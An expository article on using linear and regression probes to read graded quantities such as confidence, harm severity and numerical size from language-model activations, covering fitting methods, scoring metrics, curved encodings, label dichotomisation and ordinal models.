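# Reading graded quantities such as confidence or harm severity from neural network activations

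## How a number is read from activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. In doing so, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the activations while the network stays fixed. Probes of this kind date from about 2016, and many sort inputs into categories, such as true or false, or harmful or harmless. But many properties vary along a scale, such as the year a historical figure died, the chance that an answer is right, or the severity of a harm, which can range from a bruise to a death.

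A probe can also output a number for such properties, and how useful that number is depends on its purpose. Calibration aims to make stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. A monitor is meant to flag dangerous inputs or outputs without raising too many false alarms.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Layers then update these vectors in sequence. Within each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token.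 In Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates.

Anyone who builds a probe has to pick a token and a layer. The last token is the usual choice because attention gives it access to all the tokens before it. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) use the activation at the final token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, to predict whether it will solve a mathematics problem. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for dates and places. They ran names such as "Cleopatra" through Llama-2 and saved the activation at the last token of the name. For news headlines, they got notably better results by adding a full stop after the headline and using the activation there.

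Activations at a poorly chosen token can reflect something other than the quantity being measured. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements, found that activations at a statement's final word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true. To choose a layer, researchers usually fit one probe per layer and compare the probes on validation data kept separate from the final test data.

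### Three ways to fit a probe

The probe itself is a weighted sum:

y = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and y is the reading. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the reading measures how far along that direction an input's activation lies. If a weighted sum like this recovers a quantity, the quantity is linearly encoded.

A regression probe gets its weights from numbers. The standard method is ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

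Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is now the true value for example i. The first term penalises distance from the true values. The second penalises large weights, and it matters because there are often more coordinates than examples, so that an unpenalised fit could reproduce the training numbers exactly, noise included. Paganelli and colleagues, with 2,100 training problems, first rescale every coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, then try five values of λ from 10 to 100,000 and keep the one that does best on validation data. They also clip the readings to the range from 0 to 1, since nothing in a weighted sum keeps a predicted probability there.

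A logistic probe passes a weighted sum of activations through σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on yes-or-no labels sets the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) uses one such probe per layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The output is an estimated probability that the label is "yes", not the amount of harm.

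The difference-of-means direction, w, is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones, so finding it requires no optimisation. *The Geometry of Truth* explains why it can differ from the direction found by logistic regression. When truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not quite at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. This helps it classify statements but moves it off the truth direction, whereas the difference of means stays on it. Correcting the difference of means for how activations vary within each group gives linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s, and under idealised assumptions this is also the logistic direction.

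### Four kinds of target

The meaning of a reading depends on the numbers or labels used in the fit. A year is a measured amount, so the gap between 1810 and 1820 is as long as the gap between 1910 and 1920, and a squared error in years makes sense. Gurnee and Tegmark used the death years of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000.

Severity, meaning how bad a harm would be, is rarely measured in units. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded bad medical advice on a World Health Organization scale with the classes none, mild, moderate, severe and death. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) had annotators rate model outputs from 1, "not at all harmful", to 5, "extremely harmful". Both scales are ordinal, so the grades have an agreed order, but nobody has measured the distances between them. A ridge probe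 fitted to the digits 1 to 5 assumes that these distances are equal, for example that the step from mild to moderate is the same size as the step from severe to death. Treating the grades as unrelated classes avoids this assumption but discards their order.

Researchers cannot directly observe the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, so they ask the question repeatedly and use the share of correct answers as an estimate. This share is the model's empirical accuracy on that question. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, draw 50 answers per question. Paganelli and colleagues draw five, so their target can take only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the true chance is one half, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.22 with five answers and 0.07 with 50. A probe cannot predict this sampling noise, so even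 one that predicted the true chance exactly would get an imperfect score against targets from five answers.

In the remaining case, a direction is fitted to yes-or-no labels and its score is later treated as an amount. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fits a harm direction at each layer, then measures the cosine between that direction and a prompt's last-token activation, a number from −1 to 1. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the cosine for harmful prompts starts near zero, rises through the middle layers and ends at roughly 0.4 or more, while for harmless prompts it stays around zero. The labels only separated harmful prompts from harmless ones and had no information on which of two harmful prompts was worse. A high score could therefore reflect either severity or how closely a prompt resembles the typical harmful example in the training set, and only a test against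 graded harms can distinguish the two.

### Ranking well and being right

For measured amounts the usual score is R², the share of variation that the readings account for:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the reading and ȳ the mean of the true values. Perfect readings score 1, a probe that always outputs the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below zero. Spearman correlation looks only at rank order and ignores the values. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does the same for two classes: it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Both measure discrimination.

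Two further scores apply to probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins of similar confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) defines it as the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of cases.

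These scores can diverge widely. Suppose a model's true success rates on three questions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a probe reads 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The probe ranks the questions perfectly, but every reading is 0.3 too high. The table compares these readings with exact ones and with a constant 0.5, assuming the model attempts each question the same large number of times.

| Readings | Spearman | AUROC | R² | Brier | ECE |
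|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1 | 0.59 | −12.5 | 0.333 | 0.30 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.243 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

The probe with the perfect ranking has a worse Brier score than a constant prediction. The constant has no calibration error, although it is the same for easy and hard questions. AUROC is only 0.59 even for exact readings, because the model sometimes gets the easier question wrong and the harder one right.

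*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found the same split between ranking and calibration when it compared a real probe with a forecasting model's stated confidence. The two ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence, but the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated 0.93 confidence, its forecasts came true 70% of the time.

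Whether a reading needs accurate values or only the correct order depends on its use. A reviewer who works down a list from the highest reading needs only the order. Paganelli and colleagues need accurate values because they send each problem to the model with the highest predicted chance of success minus a penalty for its cost. A reading that is 0.3 too high for one model would distort that choice.

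### Where graded probes came from

Graded readings predate the current language models. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, studied a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images. An earlier method looked for the boundary between images with and without a concept, which works poorly for a concept like "nucleus area", so they used least squares to fit continuous measurements of cell nuclei to a layer's activations. They then measured how the network's tumour score changed along the resulting direction. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, studied grammar in ELMo and BERT, two early language networks. They looked for a matrix B such that the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² between two words' activations matches the number of steps between the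 words in the sentence's parse tree, and the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches a word's depth in the tree. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied DeepMind's self-taught chess program, using linear probes for graded concepts and logistic probes for yes-or-no concepts. From the activations after ten layers, they could predict the position score of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, with an R² above 0.75.

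### Why decoding does not show use

McGrath and colleagues interpreted that figure cautiously, because a network may hold something that merely correlates with the human concept, and a probe cannot distinguish the two. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a network that encodes only which country a place is in. A probe could still produce decent latitudes by using each country's latitude as a weight, but the latitude information would then be in the probe rather than the network. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that word associations alone can also carry a good deal of such information, using static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context.

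A related worry is that the probe learns the task itself rather than reading out what the activations already encode. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the classic check for this. The real task was to label each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its selectivity was 26 points. This is a good argument for linear probes, although the linear probe still memorised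 a lot.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to this one. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. The objection seems fair, and it suggests designing each control around the shortcut a probe is likely to use. As a control for graded chess concepts, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. To check whether its probes were picking up how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average.

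A probe that passes such a test has found information in the activations, but the network may not use it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, then decoded two of the quantities from the syntax work, depth and tree distance. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace that best encoded distance left accuracy unchanged, while deleting a random subspace of the same size lowered it by about 20 points. The models did depend on a single attention link from each closing bracket to its partner. Masking that link cut accuracy by 97 points in harder versions of the task. Removing the decoded directions from the inputs to the attention calculation also made attention to the correct bracket collapse, so it would be too strong to call the decoded information unused.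 These models had only two layers, so the result is a reason for caution about inferring use from decoding, but it doesn't show how often that inference fails in large models.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may fail even when the activations contain the information, because the information may be in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

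A reading that predicts harm is useful for a monitor whether or not the network itself uses the direction being read, as long as the correlation holds when the inputs change. That condition is hard to meet. When Sharma and colleagues tested their depth probe on brackets nested more deeply than those in its training data, the correlation with true depth fell from 0.67 to 0.38 and R² fell from 0.44 to −1.00. To support claims about what a network computes, researchers also need to alter the activations and observe the output. McGrath and colleagues warned that the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, and that the computation that follows may then be incoherent.

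## What theory says about grades and categories

The simplest way for a network to hold a quantity is along a straight line. Each extra unit then moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction:

h = z·v + r

Suppose an activation equals zv + r, where z is the quantity, v is a fixed direction and r is everything else in the activation. A weighted sum that responds to v but not to r recovers z over its whole range, so a regression probe suits this case. Networks also encode quantities in other ways, some of which limit what a linear probe can recover.

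### Lines, curves and digits

The steps along the line may shrink as the quantity grows, so that 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. This is a logarithmic code, and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that short stretches of it are straight enough for ordinary linear probes to work.

The line may also bend through several dimensions. A quantity that repeats, such as the month, needs a loop, because December has to be close to January. The line for a quantity with two ends can also be curved. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted GPT-2's activations for the years of the twentieth century and found a curve that twists through three dimensions. The years lay along the curve in nearly perfect order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99.

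They suggest that the bends are useful because later layers compute with weighted sums. On a straight line, a weighted sum can only return a rescaled and shifted z. If the curve also has a coordinate proportional to z², a weighted sum can return any quadratic function of z, such as the squared distance from 1950.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such curves to the text itself. How often two years appear near each other in text depends mainly on the gap between them. They prove that word vectors learned from counts with this property rise and fall like a sine curve along each main direction of variation as the years pass, and that the slowest waves are the largest. Similar shapes appear in large language models.

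Language models may also represent numbers digit by digit. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained a separate probe for each digit, which read it as one of ten positions on a circle. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these probes got every digit right for about 91% of held-out numbers, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that representing digits separately makes numbers less sensitive to noise. If a network represents 120 as one amount, a 1% error turns it into 121, but a 1% error in each digit is too small to change any of them. They add that the models may also represent the same number in other ways.

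### Straight probes on curved codes

A short piece of a curve is almost straight, so a linear probe can score very well on it. Suppose a network places the values from 0 to 300 around a circle, one degree per unit, so that the activation for z is (cos z°, sin z°). A least-squares probe trained on values from 60 to 120 gives the reading

y = 90 − 58.9 cos z°

Within the training range, every reading is within 0.6 of the true value, and R² is above 0.999. Outside it, the probe reads 180 as 149 and 240 as 119. It gives 120 the same reading as 240, so it doesn't even preserve the order of the values. The high R² on the training range doesn't reveal these errors. The bracket-depth probe's failure on deeper nesting is consistent with such a bend, although other causes are possible.

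In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a bent code in the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They gave the model long lists of random numbers, and it inferred the mean of the distribution behind each list. A classifier trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 transferred only to nearby pairs, and its accuracy fell as the test pair moved up the scale. A straight code could produce the same failure if the classifier's threshold stayed fixed while the values moved. The better evidence for a bend is that the best probe direction turned gradually as the mean rose. A set of probes, one for each of nine means, identified the right mean 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, so the information was present throughout.

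A single linear probe can sometimes read a quantity encoded along a curve. Modell and colleagues describe an arc in which one coordinate is proportional to the quantity z and a second changes only to keep the vector's length constant, so a weighted sum of the coordinates gives z exactly. A linear probe can also approximately read a quantity encoded as waves, because a weighted sum of enough sine curves can approximate a straight line. For a one-dimensional quantity such as time, Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that roughly halves when the number of wave components available to the probe doubles. So a linear probe can read a curved code across its whole range if the training data cover that range and the activations contain enough components.

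A probe can also read categories from the same curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a probe that learns which functions of a quantity are easiest to read with a weighted sum. Modell applied it to Llama-2's activations for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. At every layer, the easiest function to read was nearly the year itself. Other weighted sums could pick out single decades, though less accurately (R² of 0.34 to 0.44 in one middle layer). So a probe's success at classification is not evidence that the network lacks a graded code.

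### What a split throws away

The choice between grades and categories also affects the training labels. The standard case is a median split, in which researchers replace a measured quantity with "high" or "low". Let X follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let D be +1 when X is positive and −1 when it is negative. D also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between them is

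E[XD] = E|X| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Its square is 2/π, or about 0.64. If X explains some share of the variance in another variable through a linear relation, D explains only about 64% of that share.

MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues give the formula for a cut at any point in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. The correlation is multiplied by h/√(pq), where p and q are the shares of cases on each side and h is the height of the normal curve at the cut. Uneven cuts reduce the correlation much more, which matters for monitors because severe harms are usually rare. The table applies the same reasoning to several kinds of label, with equal steps between the grades.

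| Labels | Correlation with the quantity | Explainable variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal groups | 0.94 | 89% |
| Three equal groups | 0.89 | 79% |
| Two equal groups (median split) | 0.80 | 64% |
| Top 10% against the rest | 0.58 | 34% |
| Top 1% against the rest | 0.27 | 7% |

Most of the benefit of grading comes from the first few grades. Annotators who can reliably tell five levels apart lose little by using those levels instead of a continuous scale.

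In a simulated sample of 50 cases, MacCallum and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation of 0.30 between two variables. Splitting one variable at its median reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was no longer significant, and splitting both reduced it to 0.06. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 clinical trials, two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had larger standard errors than the others, even though they had more patients on average. Some of this loss of precision was unavoidable, because some outcomes, such as death, really are yes-or-no.

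Replacing graded amounts with "high" and "low" labels mainly increases the number of examples a probe needs. A probe trained on these labels still outputs a number, and it can average over many cases. If the activations are roughly normal and the quantity is linearly encoded, then with enough data logistic regression on the split labels finds the same direction as regression on the original amounts. When the relation is weak, logistic regression needs about 1.6 times as many examples (1/0.64) to find the direction equally precisely. This matters little with thousands of cheap labels, but it can be a serious problem with a few hundred expert ratings.

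### Training on extremes

Many harm classifiers learn from clear cases only, with obviously harmless texts on one side and obviously dangerous ones on the other. Suppose the two classes are the same size, centre on severity 2 and severity 9, and each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.3. Suppose also that the classifier can read the severity s perfectly. The logarithm of the odds that a case belongs to the severe class is then

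[(s − 2)² − (s − 9)²] / (2 × 1.3²) = 4.14(s − 5.5)

A case at 4.5 gets a probability of 1.6%, a case at 5.5 gets 50%, a case at 6.5 gets 98%, and a case at 7.5 gets 99.97%. These are correct probabilities that a case came from the severe group rather than the mild one, which is the distinction in the training data. But they are poor measures of severity, because nearly all the change happens between 4.5 and 6.5. Someone who reads 98% as "close to the worst possible" would be wrong, because that case is only one point above the midpoint.

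The log-odds still rise linearly with severity, so the cases stay in the same order. Anyone with a few graded cases could recover the original scale by dividing the log-odds by 4.14 and adding 5.5. Saved probabilities are less useful because rounding to two decimal places makes all cases above a severity of about 6.8 look identical.

Psychologists call the practice of keeping only cases from the top and bottom of a scale the extreme groups approach. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) warn that it affects standardised effect sizes and reliability as well as statistical power. Probes have an equivalent problem, because an AUROC near 1 on extreme cases is weak evidence that the readings can separate a 5 from a 6.

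Even the order fails if the extremes differ in something besides severity. Suppose the mild examples are all about cooking and the severe ones are all about weapons. Let the activations also carry a topic coordinate t, which is −1 for cooking and +1 for weapons, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each class. If topic and severity vary independently within each class, the log-odds become

4.14(s − 5.5) + 22.2t

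A cooking question with severity 9, perhaps about serving someone a deadly mushroom, scores −7.7 and gets a probability below 0.1%. A weapons question with severity 2, perhaps about the history of the musket, scores +7.7 and gets a probability above 99.9%. The classifier ranks the less severe question higher, although it would sort new examples from its two training groups almost perfectly.

Regression helps here only if the labels vary within each topic. If every cooking example is labeled 2 and every weapons example is labeled 9, least squares finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis and makes the same mistake. If the labels are the actual grades, some cooking questions will score 1 and others 4. This variation lets least squares separate severity from topic, at least partly when the activations are noisy. The most direct remedy is to collect mild and severe cases on the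 same topic, which also helps a classifier.

### Confidence as a special case

For confidence, the contrast between regression and classification mostly disappears. Suppose an answer is right with probability q, let Y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the probe's reading. The expected squared error is

E[(p − Y)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a probe gives a reading of p for an answer that has probability q of being right, its expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the reading, so the error is smallest when p = q. If q is 0.7, the expected error is 0.21 for a reading of 0.7, 0.25 for a reading of 0.5 and 0.30 for a reading of 1. Training a regression probe on right-or-wrong labels therefore moves its readings toward probabilities, even though every label is 0 or 1.

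Logistic regression minimises a different error, the log loss, which is −log p when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. The expected log loss is also lowest at p = q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Training a probe on a model's empirical accuracy is equivalent to training it on the separate right-or-wrong labels. If the model answers a question k times and gets a share a right, and the probe predicts p, the squared errors against the k labels add up to k(p − a)² plus a constant. Repeated answers make the target for each question more precise, but the probe still estimates the same quantity.

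Besides the need to clip the readings of a plain weighted sum, the two methods differ in the compromises they make when neither formula fits the true probabilities. Under squared error, predicting 0.010 when the true probability is 0.001 is exactly as bad as predicting 0.509 when it is 0.500. The first error overstates the risk tenfold, and log loss penalizes it about 40 times as much as the second. This makes log loss more suitable for rare events, provided that the labels are accurate, since one wrong label on a confident prediction can also produce a very large penalty.

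None of this carries over to severity, because the expected value of a yes-or-no harm label is still only a probability.

### Likely harms and serious harms

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, use "harm" for damage that has already occurred and "risk" for the possibility of future damage, which involves both its likelihood and its severity. Someone who has to choose between cases needs both parts. Suppose one request has a 30% chance of causing a harm that costs 1, and another has a 2% chance of causing a harm that costs 100. Their expected losses are

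0.30 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.02 × 100 = 2

The second request has almost seven times the expected harm of the first, but a perfectly calibrated probability of harm ranks the first one higher. If a human review prevents the harm but has a burden equal to 0.5 units of harm, only the second request is worth reviewing. Ranking by severity would order these two correctly, but it would rank a terrible harm too high when that harm has almost no chance of happening.

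This calculation also requires knowing how many times worse one harm is than another, and ordinal grades give only the order. In the example, the second request is worse only if its harm is more than 15 times as bad as the first's. Two people could agree on every grade and still disagree about which request to review. Training a probe on grades can't resolve this, so whoever runs the monitor has to decide how much worse each grade is than the others.

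### Models for ordered grades

The usual model for ordinal grades is the cumulative-link model. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter*, set it out for search results that people have graded by relevance. The model computes one score f for each case and learns a set of cut points in increasing order, φ₁ ≤ φ₂ ≤ …, that are the same for all cases. The probability of a grade of at least l is

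P(grade ≥ l) = σ(f − φₗ)

and the probability of exactly grade l is P(grade ≥ l) − P(grade ≥ l + 1). For a probe, f is a weighted sum of activations. The gaps between cut points can differ, so the model does not need a ridge probe's assumption of equal steps. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) includes an ordinal probe among five that it fits to essays graded for language proficiency.

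As an example, take the five classes none, mild, moderate, severe and death, with cut points at 0, 1, 4 and 6. A case with a score of 3 then gets these probabilities:

| Grade | Probability | Assumed cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 7.2% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 61.2% | 5 | 3.1 |
| Severe | 22.2% | 30 | 6.6 |
| Death | 4.7% | 100 | 4.7 |

The most likely grade is moderate, which has a loss of 5, but the expected loss is 14.5. The model provides the probabilities needed to calculate expected loss, so an operator can change the losses without retraining it. Poorly calibrated probabilities can still make the result inaccurate.

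The model assumes that the same direction works for every cut point. A more flexible version trains a yes-or-no classifier with its own direction for each cut point ("at least mild", "at least moderate" and so on). This works better when the grades are encoded along a curve, but the rarest grades may have too few examples to fit a direction well.

Yan and colleagues compared these options on Web30K, a set of search results with relevance grades from 0 to 4. A network trained with squared error predicted the right grade 55% of the time. The cumulative-link model and a classifier that ignored the order of the grades were both right about 60% of the time. So treating the grades as evenly spaced numbers reduced accuracy, and using their order did not help. Web30K has more than two million training documents, and the order could matter more when graded examples are scarce.

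Comparisons between pairs of cases avoid the spacing problem in another way. In *Ordinal Regression via Binary Preference vs Simple Regression*, Su, Mao and colleagues (2022) predict a case's rating by judging whether it ranks above each of many cases with known ratings, then finding its place among them. In their first test, a simplified version that took its comparisons from an ordinary regression model beat that model's own predictions on only nine of 16 benchmark tasks. Still, the method shows that yes-or-no judgements can produce a graded reading if there are enough of them along the scale.

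### When categories are the better choice

MacCallum and colleagues allow that discarding grades might be defensible if the differences within each category are only error, or if some benefit makes up for the lost information.

Error is a concern for severity ratings. Vei and colleagues cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, often rate the severity of the same incident differently. They conclude that severity should be rated on an ordinal scale, without exact numbers. They also object to two-way labels such as "minor" and "severe" because these can hide important differences.

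Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, defend splitting a graded score into two categories. The Alda score rates how well a patient with bipolar disorder responds to lithium, from 0 to 10, and researchers often count 7 or more as a response. The study used ratings by 59 raters of 12 written cases, each with an agreed correct score. It measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing a rating reduces uncertainty about the correct score. Once the assumed noise was high enough, the two-category version carried more information than the full scale. In simulations, the split did better when ratings were much less reliable at one end of the scale, while the continuous scale was generally better when reliability was even.

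The data-processing inequality shows that cutting a scale in two cannot add information when both versions come from the same ratings with the same noise. The calculation by Nunes and colleagues adds as much assumed noise to each of the two broad classes as to each single score, which favours the split, because a broad class rests on many more ratings. A narrower version of the argument is sound. When raters cannot tell some grades apart, merging those grades loses little information and leaves fewer quantities to estimate from scarce data. For severity, this might mean merging "none" with "mild" while keeping "severe" separate from "death".

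The other defence is that actions are discrete, such as whether a monitor raises an alarm or a clinician treats a patient. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, says that decisions require categories but the statistical analysis does not. A commenter on Erik's post gives the example of a track coach, who must pick a team but does not use a stopwatch that shows only "fast" and "slow". A graded reading also lets the operator move the threshold when the consequences of errors change or reviewers become overloaded.

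The argument for measuring severity on a scale and setting the alarm threshold later assumes that the probe is equally accurate at all severities, which a linear probe may not be. A regression probe uses a single direction, fitted to keep errors small over the whole scale, including cases far from any decision threshold. If the activations represent severity along a curve, the direction that best separates severity 7 from severity 9 may differ from the one fitted to the whole scale. A classifier trained on cases just above and just below the alarm threshold can find the local direction and may make fewer mistakes there. But the operator has to fix the threshold in advance, and moving it later means labelling new cases and training again.

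## Decoding the size of numbers

A number written in the prompt is the easiest graded quantity to test, because researchers know its true value exactly and can measure how far off each reading is.

### Approximate values

In an early test, described in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave 9,000 addition questions to two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. The numbers had two to ten digits, with 1,000 questions for each length. Because the values ran from 10 to nearly 10 billion, they trained ridge probes to predict log₂ of each value from the activation at the number's last digit. "Linearly" in the title therefore means that a weighted sum of the activation's components recovers the logarithm of the value.

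R² was high at every layer, but fewer than half of the readings at any layer came within 1% of the true number. Both can be true because the numbers are so spread out. The standard deviation of log₂ in such a dataset is about 8.6, so a probe with a typical error of 0.1 in log₂, or about 7% of the number, would still have an R² above 0.999.

A probe that detected only how many digits a number has would score about 0.99. Probes on the first layer of the smaller Llama-2 model came close to detecting only this, since their readings bunched together for numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the readings followed the true values closely, and in late layers they became noisier again. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the printed one. The probes for the printed numbers had consistently smaller errors, so the activations held information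 about the numbers beyond their length. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 units did no better than the linear one.

### Even steps or shrinking steps

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, studied how models space numbers in their activations. They took groups of numbers around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and saved the activation at an equals sign just before the model repeated the number. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most, without using the numbers' values. Along this direction, they measured the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grew with each tenfold step. This factor would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced and 1 if the spacing were logarithmic.

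The factors for six models ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, so all six heavily compressed large numbers. The result for Llama-3.1-8B means little, though, because its numbers were only weakly ordered along the chosen direction (a Spearman correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 for the others).

When AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted the direction to the numbers themselves with partial least squares, a relative of regression, the factors rose to between 1.15 and about 15. They explain that fitting to the target makes the projection's spacing more like the target's. Regression probes are affected in the same way, so they can give evenly spaced readings of a curved code.

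String length may account for some of the compression. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random letter strings of matching lengths, treating each string as a number in base 26. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings were almost as well ordered as the numbers (0.89 versus 0.94) and had nearly the same growth factor. In Llama-2 and GPT-2, the letter strings were poorly ordered.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* approaches the question with representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between activations with the distances that a theory predicts. For numbers, the analysis had four steps:

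1. Run 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 through the model in five different sentences, and average the activations for each number.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of averages, which gives 325 distances.
3. Calculate the distances each theory predicts, |a − b| for even spacing and |log a − log b| for a logarithmic code.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the measured and predicted distances, and compare it with the correlations after shuffling the numbers' labels.

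Under even spacing, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 110, while under a logarithmic code the first distance is about seven times the second. In the layers of Llama-3-8B with the clearest structure, logarithmic distances correlated with the measured distances at 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fit better at every layer in the second half of both main models. The size of the logarithmic gap explained 55% to 63% of the variance in distances, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%.

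Zhu and colleagues fitted the logarithm, so their result agrees with the logarithmic code that AlQuabeh and colleagues found. The study describes Zhu and colleagues' code as linear and uses local straightness to reconcile the two results. Local straightness could not explain Zhu and colleagues' success, because a logarithm is far from straight between 10 and 10 billion. The argument matters more for probes trained on raw values over a narrow range, such as recent years.

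Rank correlations also can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions, a limitation acknowledged in the study. A separate code for the last digit would hardly have shown up, because every test number above 10 except 15 ends in zero. The study's plan was to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly, which never happened.

In a later paper, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) found an extra gap between one-digit and two-digit numbers in all six models tested. Whether two numbers fell on opposite sides of this boundary explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance in distances, on top of the logarithm. The effect was larger at 100, but absent at 15 and at the line between cold and hot temperatures. It appeared even in Llama-3, which uses one token each for 9 and 10, so a change in the number of tokens cannot be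 the whole cause. A graded reading may therefore jump at 10 or 100 because the number gained a digit.

### What probes recover and what models answer

The size of a number is harder to read accurately from activations when the notation varies. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. They trained linear probes to predict log₂ of each number from the activation at its last token. The best probe for Mistral-7B, trained on both decimal and scientific notation, had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%.

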